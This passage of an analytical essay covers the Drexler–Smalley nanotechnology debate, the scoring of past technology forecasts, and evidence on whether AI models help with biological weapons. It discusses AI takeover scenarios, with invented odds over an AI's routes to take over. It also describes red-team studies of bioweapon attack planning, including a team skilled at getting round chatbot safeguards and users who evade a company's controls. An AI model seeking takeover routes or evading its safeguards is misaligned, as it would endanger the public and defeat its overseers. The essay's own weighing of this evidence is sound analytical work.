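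### The letters of 2003

Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need fingers. In the exchange that Baum published, Smalley agreed that enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, and Drexler's Foresight Institute presented this as a change of position. But Smalley added that enzymes work in water and therefore cannot make steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology.

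Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Dry machines would steer molecules together and keep them away from everything else they might react with. He was right that making such materials does not require water-based life, since chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Smalley then said that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". This objection concerned known methods, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations.

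Smalley ended by treating the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. But someone can lack a working strategy and still believe a technology is possible, as Szilard did with the nuclear chain reaction in 1934.

Both men also cared about what the public would conclude. Smalley, a leading advocate of a national research programme, believed that talk of dangers threatened support for it and accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Drexler wanted the United States to pursue molecular manufacturing and compared not doing so to unilateral disarmament. He also quoted Smalley's own version of Clarke's law against him.

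It isn't obvious who the domain experts are here. Freitas and Merkle compare chemists who judge nanofactories to Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy's expertise was in a different kind of explosive, whereas Smalley did know about chemical reactions, which are what mechanosynthesis consists of. The comparison is therefore a better reply to Smalley's doubts about factory design than to his doubts about whether the reactions would go as planned.

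### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked the National Research Council to assess a narrower subject, self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when they freeze. *A Matter of Size* (2006) found this feasible for materials and for moderately complex devices, which manufacturers were already making. The Council's committee also chose to consider proposals like Drexler's.

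It argues that size matters so much because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of parts. If each step goes wrong once in a million times, a product with a million steps comes out perfect 37% of the time, and one with ten million steps comes out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Living cells and ordinary factories limit mistakes by sorting and checking parts along the way, so a nanofactory would probably have to do the same.

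The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. A model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that the systems he proposed could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory.

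That verdict supports neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's claim that the principles were sound and only the engineering remained. The committee placed Drexler's work in the same tradition as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and recent studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space a few decades after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### What happened in the laboratory

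By 2006 researchers could do some chemistry one molecule at a time. The National Research Council described one team that used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple reaction, and another that put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The Council saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns at the scale of atoms, although the experiments were slow and very difficult.

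Diamond proved more difficult to work with than silicon. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had argued in 2004 that even the most basic proposed reaction was "practically near-impossible", but he approved of the research and joined Freitas and Merkle's project, the Nanofactory Collaboration. According to titotal, his team was the only one in the project doing experiments. It began in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. Researchers can repair a damaged tip on silicon by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back.

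The team could not see the surface well enough to find out whether the carbon tool worked. It moved to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a mechanical switch. Moriarty's pessimism was justified for that laboratory and those instruments, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether the reaction itself is possible.

Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used such a tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional object. IBM researchers had spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms 33 years earlier. Researchers mostly push atoms across a flat surface, and routinely picking one up and putting it down is much harder. Other approaches have gone further. A British team built a molecular arm that moves a cargo molecule from one side to the other when the acidity changes, and another group used a robot made of folded DNA against tumours in mice. Both use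 soft, flexible molecules in liquid, which is closer to the chemistry Smalley accepted than to Drexler's dry factory.

Enthusiasts' forecasts have mostly been too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported Drexler's rough estimate of 2015 and himself guessed no later than 2010. Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019 for a first assembler or nanofactory. They added the 45 years between the first hand-operated and the first automatic self-copying machines to the dates when biologists had reassembled a living amoeba from parts, though there was little reason to expect the same interval twice. The collaboration hoped to have mass assembly by 2023 and factories on sale by 2030.

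### "Diamondoid bacteria" as a premise

Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, and titotal traces the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a 2021 post by Yudkowsky. The phrase makes the machines sound like something specialists study, but the specialists were studying mechanosynthesis with diamond, and they did not complete the first step. Titotal guesses that Drexler-style nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if they ever come, and that they will not be made of diamondoid.

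Titotal expected AI to help with calculations and some microscope work, but thought that ordering parts, preparing samples and finding out what went wrong would still take time. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the estimate of its help with theory is out of date. Whether the point about laboratory work still holds depends on how far machines can take over the physical tasks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied in the comments on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that the diamond plan was beside the point. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligent AIs could build some powerful nanofactory within a few years. He put the chance of that at about 50%, a number he admitted making up, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at about 5%. Titotal thought it more than 95% likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria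 is possible in some material, but guessed that the million AIs would not build a nanofactory in that time.

Titotal and Kokotajlo nearly agree about physical law but disagree about how quickly AIs could develop nanotechnology. Titotal thinks the AIs would have to work at the pace of human laboratory staff or spend years building an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thinks people would do only the manual work, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two.

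Dropping diamondoid makes the scenario more probable, because it allows many more designs. But another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that stiffness would let Drexler's machines work with atomic precision, and that softer ones would behave much more like living cells, with random movement and constant repairs. Drexler's detailed analysis is about stiff machines, so someone defending an AI scenario that no longer needs them can't use it to show what is attainable. They have to rely on the example of living cells and on a general expectation that a more intelligent system would find a way.

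Readers on the forum LessWrong argued in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* about whether this should change anyone's mind. One commenter compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who predicts that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and who, when an engineer says the boilers are fine, predicts that it will hit a sandbar instead. Another replied that the passenger's real prediction was that someone would sabotage the ship, and that exploding boilers were only an example of how.

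Both have a point, and how much each point matters depends on the number of other routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has five independent ways to take over and each has a 30% chance of being workable. The chance that at least one works is 83%, and ruling one out lowers it to 76%. If there were only two ways, ruling one out would lower the chance from 51% to 30%. Losing the nanotechnology example should therefore make anyone somewhat less confident that an AI could take over, and much less confident if they had few other examples in mind.

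### What would change minds

The absence of a nanofactory is evidence that nanofactories are infeasible only to the extent that people have tried to build one. Suppose that, if nanofactories are feasible, the small effort so far had a 10% chance of producing a convincing demonstration. Its failure then has a Bayes factor of 0.9, and somebody who started out 50% confident that nanofactories are feasible should move to about 47%. If a huge programme with an 80% chance of success had failed instead, the same person should drop to about 17%. One team's ten months of work with diamond is much closer to the small effort than to the huge programme.

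The lack of a proof that nanofactories are impossible also does little to support Drexler. Nobody can check every design, so such a proof would probably be missing even if nanofactories could not work. Freitas and Merkle would accept a single feasible design as proof that they can work, but a design on paper may still fail when somebody builds it.

Sceptics should take molecular nanotechnology more seriously if a tool places carbon atoms on diamond, releases them, reloads and repeats the process, with images confirming each step. A small solid object built this way would be stronger evidence, particularly if the team measured how often steps failed. Believers should lose confidence if researchers learn to image diamond reliably, try many tools and materials, and still keep getting the wrong reaction.

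Freitas notes that the gray goo danger depends on assemblers that can copy themselves at room temperature for generations without error. If mechanosynthesis worked only in extreme cold, a refrigerated factory might still be possible, but machines that multiply in the open air would not.

The disagreement between Kokotajlo and titotal could shift sooner, because it depends on how fast laboratory work can be done. Kokotajlo's case would be stronger if an automated laboratory did Moriarty's ten months of surface preparation and tip repair in a few weeks. titotal would have the better case if AI systems produced thousands of promising designs that then had to wait for people to prepare samples.

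## How technology forecasts score when all of them are counted

Nuclear energy and nanotechnology are only two cases, and people who write about AI retell them because each makes a point. They often cite flight too. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one man through the air would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". Two years later, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a petrol-powered machine made of wood, wire and cotton cloth.

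Newcomb's reasoning was better than the quotation suggests. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. His arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed. A machine that flies about 1.4 times as fast can carry twice the weight on each square metre, and petrol engines were becoming light enough to provide that speed.

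The same article contains dismissals that hardly anyone quotes. Congress had paid for an attempt to make rain in Texas with dynamite, and Newcomb sided with the scientists who called it absurd. He also doubted that steerable balloons would ever carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions. He was right about the rain and mostly right about the balloons. He did not change his mind about flight. In October 1903, in a line that Todayinsci reproduces, he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would see "the natural forces which will enable us to fly from continent to continent", by which he meant forces that nobody had yet discovered. Scientific American later quoted his conclusion that clever improvements to existing means would be as futile in the future as they had been in the past.

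Wilbur Wright made a similar mistake, though he was much better placed to judge. In November 1908 he told a French audience that in 1901 he had predicted to his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. He said the error had made him avoid all predictions since, but in a letter from January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He also noted that French rivals had promised to surpass the Wrights within three months, and that two years had since passed. The rivals had been too optimistic, but Wright was again too pessimistic, since Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909.

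### Why quotations cannot give an error rate

When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American asked what Newcomb would say if he were still alive. Nobody had a similar reason to bring up his correct dismissal of rainmaking. People retell a wrong dismissal once somebody does the thing, but no event reminds them of a correct one, so they forget it along with the proposal.

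To calculate an error rate, we need to know how many dismissals were wrong and how many there were in all. A collection of quotations provides only some of the wrong ones. Twenty quotations dismissing proposals that later worked could come from experts who dismissed a thousand proposals and were wrong 2% of the time, or from experts who dismissed only 25 and were wrong 80% of the time.

Some of the forgotten dismissals covered whole classes of proposals. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines and solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. Inventors and amateurs kept submitting such work elsewhere, and none of it has succeeded. Counting each rejected design as a separate expert judgement would give an extremely low error rate, but that rate would be a poor guide to proposals on which competent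 people disagree. The error rate therefore depends on which dismissals are counted, as well as on whether anybody remembers them.

### Promises that came too early

Some well-known optimistic forecasts were also wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine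 had misquoted him.

Simon and Newell were right that a computer could become the best chess player, but they expected it too soon. Wright made the opposite mistake in 1901, when he doubted that he would live to see powered flight, which he was about to achieve himself. In both cases, the people closest to the work got the date wrong by decades.

Physicists made the same kind of mistake about fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. Homi Bhabha, who presided over a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had split lithium nuclei with protons in the 1930s, said he was 90% certain that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion. His laboratory withdrew the claim within months because the neutrons it had detected came from another process. Karnofsky's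 *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes a 1960 passage in which Arthur C. Clarke imagined factories running on cheap fusion power, perhaps before the end of the century.

Some forecast dates for fusion power depended on funding. A 1980 US law set a goal of a demonstration plant around 2000, but Congress did not provide the money the plan assumed, so the missed date is weaker evidence against the engineers than it looks. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. The result settled a question of physics, but it was still far from a working power station, because the lasers had drawn some 300 megajoules from the grid.

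Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, but in 2022 it withdrew its support from the company developing the technology. Elon Musk promised a drive across the United States without human control by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Neither happened on time. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early for people in Phoenix, and much more than that for people in most other places.

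Companies also have reasons to announce early dates, which attract investors and staff. Critics picked these promises because they failed, just as other people picked Newcomb's article. To find out how often forecasters are wrong, somebody has to take a whole list of forecasts and score every one by a fixed rule.

### Scoring whole lists

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel judge these forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted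 as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

The panel gave high marks to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and low marks to those of human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that the trend towards cheaper and more capable electronics was already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend it.

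Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than a 45% success rate justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker. But they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Those odds range from 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the hundred innovations on the first list were more than 83% likely.

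Military forecasters did better on a similar test. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about 2020 from five writers from the 1990s, one of whom was writing a thriller. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored each statement from 0 to 1. A statement earned full credit if anyone in the world had a tested prototype of the technology, sold it or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found a gap in the same direction.

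That is a good result, but the scoring rule was lenient, because an army may never adopt a prototype that works. The assessors also finished about two years before the deadline, and both authors held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in long-range forecasting being useful.

In both studies, the unfulfilled forecasts predicted technologies too early, if those technologies ever arrive. This follows partly from the studies' design, which counted a technology that arrived well before the deadline as a success and ignored technologies that nobody predicted. Forecasters could therefore get a perfect score even if they missed half of the technologies that arrived. Kott and Perconti call the lack of any count of missed technologies perhaps the most profound limitation of their work.

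*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins's team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, mostly from the 1960s to 1990, and could verify 435. Of those, 152 (35%) succeeded, and the success rate for technology forecasts was 37%. Overall, events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. This comparison excludes forecasts of things that have never happened, which have no date to compare and would add to the errors on the optimistic side.

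The two rules can give opposite results for the same forecast. Suppose someone forecast in 1990 that a device would exist by 2020. If the device appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but it would fall outside Mullins's allowed window of 2011 to 2029 and count as a failure. If the device appeared in 2025, the results would be reversed.

In Mullins's study, expert forecasts succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 48% for forecasts that extended a numerical trend. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the 16% figure is almost entirely that study's score. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations projection of urban and rural population, and projecting population is a different task from predicting an invention. Some of the RAND forecasts were also odd. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal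 weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Mullins and two colleagues, 2013), found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. The experts may therefore have scored low because the scoring rule was based on dates, which they predict less well. The errors in the earlier study were evenly divided between too early and too late.

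Predictions of human-level AI are harder to score. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions made since the 1950s. Human-level AI had not arrived, so every date that had passed was too early, and the rest could not yet be scored. More than a third of the forecasters predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whatever year that was. If forecasters had been converging on the true date, they would have named about the same year in 1970 as in 2000, but the predicted dates kept getting later. Armstrong and Sotala also found little difference between the predictions of experts and those of other people, or between the predictions that had failed and the newer ones.

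*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. If the second survey's median is closer to the truth, many researchers in the first survey gave dates that were too late, the opposite of Simon's error.

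### Generous and strict graders

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the record of past futurists is good enough to justify taking long-range forecasts of AI seriously. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Of the predictions looking at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad.

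In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky argues that these were casual guesses, whereas people who forecast AI today spend thousands of hours on evidence and state probabilities. Even if careful work does no better than Asimov did, a claim with about a 50% chance of being right still deserves attention when the stakes are high.

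A software engineer who graded well-known futurists much more strictly came to the opposite conclusion. None of those with enough clear predictions to score got more than about 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59, or 7%, on a list that one of his business partners had cited to support a claim that he was 86% accurate. The engineer complains that futurists apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they know only superficially. People with detailed knowledge did much better. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, for example, foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software. But the engineer chose these successful forecasters from memory, which introduces the same bias as choosing failures from memory.

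Part of the disagreement is about how to count near misses. Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or nearly right. If those predictions count as misses, Asimov drops to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. All three are still far above Kurzweil's 7%, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as the choice of forecasters and how literally the grader reads a prediction.

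Easy predictions also raise a score. Heinlein got credit for saying there would be no time travel, and Kurzweil for expecting no great economic collapse. A person who mixes safe predictions with wild ones can have a respectable average even if every wild one fails, and the wild ones are what matter in an argument about AI. Heinlein fits this description. Arb rated 17 of his resolved predictions as difficult, and only one was right. But Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions (48% and 58%) than on the rest. Their results support Karnofsky, although the graders were guessing decades later how surprising each prediction had been.

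Most of graders' discretion comes from vague wording. Albright's judges agreed about a forecast of satellite broadcasts but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", a phrase so broad that almost any exercise class could satisfy it. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". That can make a cautious author look wrong, or credit an author with predicting something they only called possible. The same 81 military statements scored 76% on average credit, 81% if half-right counted as right, and 89% if research that still looked promising was enough.

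Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but denies that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. Critics tend to merge these two failings. For example, Kahn and Wiener got 45 out of a hundred specific inventions right over 33 years, which would be a respectable result for someone who claimed 45% confidence but a very poor one for someone who claimed 90%.

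### What to expect, and the missing count of denials

As a rough starting point based on these scores, someone who knows only that a serious forecaster expects a specific technology to exist in ten to thirty years might give it a 35% to 50% chance of arriving more or less on time. For computing, communications and sensing, something nearer 80% is defensible. These figures are loose because the studies used different rules and none of them sampled forecasts at random. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is more pessimistic about the studies and finds serious limitations in all of them. Its author, Muehlhauser, had commissioned Mullins's analysis to get a clearer answer, but found that difficult to learn from as well.

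These scores do not show how often experts are right when they call something impossible. If 60% of predicted inventions fail to arrive on time, it does not follow that 60% of denials are correct. Forecasters list inventions they expect, while experts usually reject as impossible things that somebody else has proposed, so the two kinds of statement concern different technologies.

A few studies come close to answering the question. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, and expertise made little difference. This counts against the idea that sceptics are especially unreliable. But someone can predict that horses will remain in use without believing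 that cars are impossible, so the study doesn't directly test claims of impossibility.

Kott and Perconti describe a study of mental health care in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine developments would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, thirteen of the eighteen forecasts had proved right. The five wrong forecasts could include anywhere from none to five of the nine denials. Kott and Perconti's list also includes several denials, all by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. One was that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, which soldiers watching live video from drones have since disproved. Their study averages these denials with the other forecasts. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever", but Albright's score covers only the hundred innovations they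 expected.

Denials are hard to score because "never" cannot be confirmed on any date, so a count made today treats every denial not yet disproved as correct so far. Denials with conditions are harder still. Newcomb's allowed for a new metal, and the Wrights' engine had a crankcase made of aluminium, which had become cheap only about ten years before he wrote. A lenient grader might give him some credit for that, although he knew about aluminium in 1901 and still expected the first flyer to carry an insect. Forecasters avoid both problems when they give a probability, a date and a precise description of the event, as experts and superforecasters did in a 2022 tournament that included questions about AI.

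## Expert claims about AI and biological weapons

The public argument about AI and biological weapons contains few forecasts precise enough to score. It consists mostly of general statements by experts, which other people repeat, often in a stronger form. In repeating them, people mix up four claims: that an AI system supplies useful information, that somebody using it can complete a task such as writing a plan or finishing a laboratory procedure, that somebody can make a working weapon, and that an attack is likely. Evidence for one claim is at best weak evidence for the next.

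### Amodei's two to three years

The best-known early warning came from Dario Amodei, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply specialist knowledge missing from Google and textbooks. Amodei reported that models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from them, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers put safeguards in place.

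Amodei made a claim about information, and he gave a date and a condition for it. He did not say that anyone had made anything with a model's help, or that an attack was likely.

Stronger versions of the claim appeared at once, including one of his own. In his spoken statement, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he left out the condition about safeguards and said that AI would enable many more actors "to carry out large-scale biological attacks". In the written version, he referred only to their technical capability. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". According to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), he said that AI could help "otherwise unskilled" people develop such weapons, although in his written testimony he did not say how little skill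 would be enough.

The estimated two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Nobody can judge whether the estimate was right by looking for attacks, because it was about capability and because Anthropic and other companies added safeguards. A fair test would have to use models without those safeguards.

### Experiments without a comparison group

Later in 2023, in *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous critic 1a3orn checked the evidence behind warnings of this kind by following up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That policy paper was about open models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers cannot enforce safeguards once they are released.

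1a3orn wanted evidence on whether people could get the same information elsewhere with little extra trouble, and whether a lack of information is what stops them from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would do little to prevent one. If a similar obstacle accounts for nearly all the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a well-informed chatbot adds little danger.

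The experiment that advocates cited most often could not answer either question. Students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic, and they collected a good deal of relevant information. The experiment had no comparison group using a search engine. A follow-up study also lacked one, and some of its authors later accepted that it did not show that current open models raised the risk. Yet the Center for AI Safety's policy paper cited the student experiment for the claim that chatbots can provide "step-by-step instructions" for creating deadly pathogens. It also cited OpenAI's own account of GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, although OpenAI had written that those compounds were "publicly available online".

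1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence in the set, but objected that nobody outside the company could see the data behind them.

The critique also overstated the policy paper's position by presenting it as an argument for banning powerful open models. Readers replied that the paper said developers should assess the risks before a release, and that a footnote stated "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". The critique leaves the main question open, because the experiments could not have shown whether a chatbot was harmless or dangerous.

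### RAND's red teams

RAND then ran an experiment that compared attack planning with and without a language model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed twelve teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

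The teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and the teams without one scored 3.52. A difference this large would often arise by chance (*p* = 0.64). No plan was a sound basis for an attack.

However, the experiment had only twelve teams, so it could have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. This rules out a large benefit for teams like these, but not an improvement of about a fifth in the average plan.

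Differences between the teams affected the scores more than the models did. An extra team of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards wrote the highest-scoring plan, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of published research, not its use of the model. Two other extra teams, with little experience of either biology or language models, came last and third from last despite having a model. No equally inexperienced team worked without one, so the study could not measure how much a model helps novices. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly tested that model's safeguards.

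The finding was about planning, but it was soon presented as a finding about attacks. RAND wrote in its own abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". DailyAI told readers that ChatGPT would not tell them "anything you can't already Google", although RAND had not named the models it tested. Mouton and colleagues had written that they did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

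OpenAI ran a similar study with individuals instead of teams and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in creating biological threats. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that even this wording may overstate what the study showed. Both studies tested whether people could find information, and nobody in either study tried to create anything.

Later summaries went further still. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a US commission's conclusion that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information. It cites, among other sources, a 2023 report by Mouton's team. RAND's summary of its interim report from that year, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, leaves the operational impact of AI as "a subject for future research".

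*The AI Risk Spectrum* also overstates the evidence for danger. Under the heading of biological risk, it describes a model that designed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. The molecules were chemicals rather than organisms, and existed only as designs on a computer.

### From "no evidence" to "cannot rule it out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons. In June, according to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, OpenAI announced that it expected its next models to reach its "high" risk category. That category covers models that could give novices meaningful help they could not get otherwise, so it accounts for 1a3orn's point about substitutes.

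Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but that it had not established that it had. Retellings often treat its decision as a finding that the model was dangerous. The RAND study looked for evidence that AI helped, while Anthropic looked for enough evidence that it did not. Both kinds of evidence can be lacking when a model's effects are uncertain, so "no significant difference" in 2024 and stricter safeguards in 2025 do not contradict each other. The models had also improved greatly in between.

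The decision came 22 months after Amodei's testimony, which makes his estimate look accurate, but the same company made the forecast, set the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result. "We cannot rule it out" is also weaker than "AI can fill in all the missing pieces".

RAND soon published an argument for the other side. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments underestimated the danger because they assumed that a weapon-maker needs tacit knowledge. As a counterexample, they cited the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for his 2011 attack without formal training. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus.

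The conversations show what information the models gave, which experts assessed by reading it. Nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. In the explosives case, an untrained person did complete a difficult technical task from written sources, but chemicals are more predictable than living things. The summary of the final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), nevertheless presents the conversations as showing that models can already guide motivated users "to develop biological weapons". The RAND studies cited for and against the risk are by different researchers, who tested different models in different ways.

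### Warnings and reassurance in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's interpretation of the cases "as evidence not of the imminence of biological threats", but of research linked to worrying states whose users routinely evade Anthropic's controls. The caveat about imminence suggests that the company was not only trying to alarm people.

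The same article reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Some 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Because this answer combines a claim about the present with a forecast, it doesn't show how many thought AI was already increasing the risk. Amodei's forecast three years earlier also covered two to three years. National security experts also know more about who might want a biological weapon than about the laboratory work needed to make one, such as keeping cell cultures alive.

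Other warnings that month were about information. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Much of biology can be used for both good and harm, and the remark includes no estimate of how much of the work of making a weapon the information would save.

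Anthropic has two thresholds for a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

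MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI gives birth to a biological weapon"), a Japanese version of a September 2026 article, reports that quite a few scientists consider present measures sufficient. This is a judgement about defences, so someone could hold it while believing that AI helps weapon-makers a good deal but that other barriers stop them.

One such barrier is the screening of orders by companies that make DNA. The Belfer Center considers this screening a major gap because existing US frameworks cover federally funded research but do not bind all private suppliers. The scientists who feel reassured and the policy researchers who do not may therefore disagree more about law and enforcement than about biology.

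### The tacit knowledge argument

The most serious case for doubt is older than chatbots. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists about what had held them up. The answer was rarely equipment or published information. Kathleen Vogel makes a related case in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*

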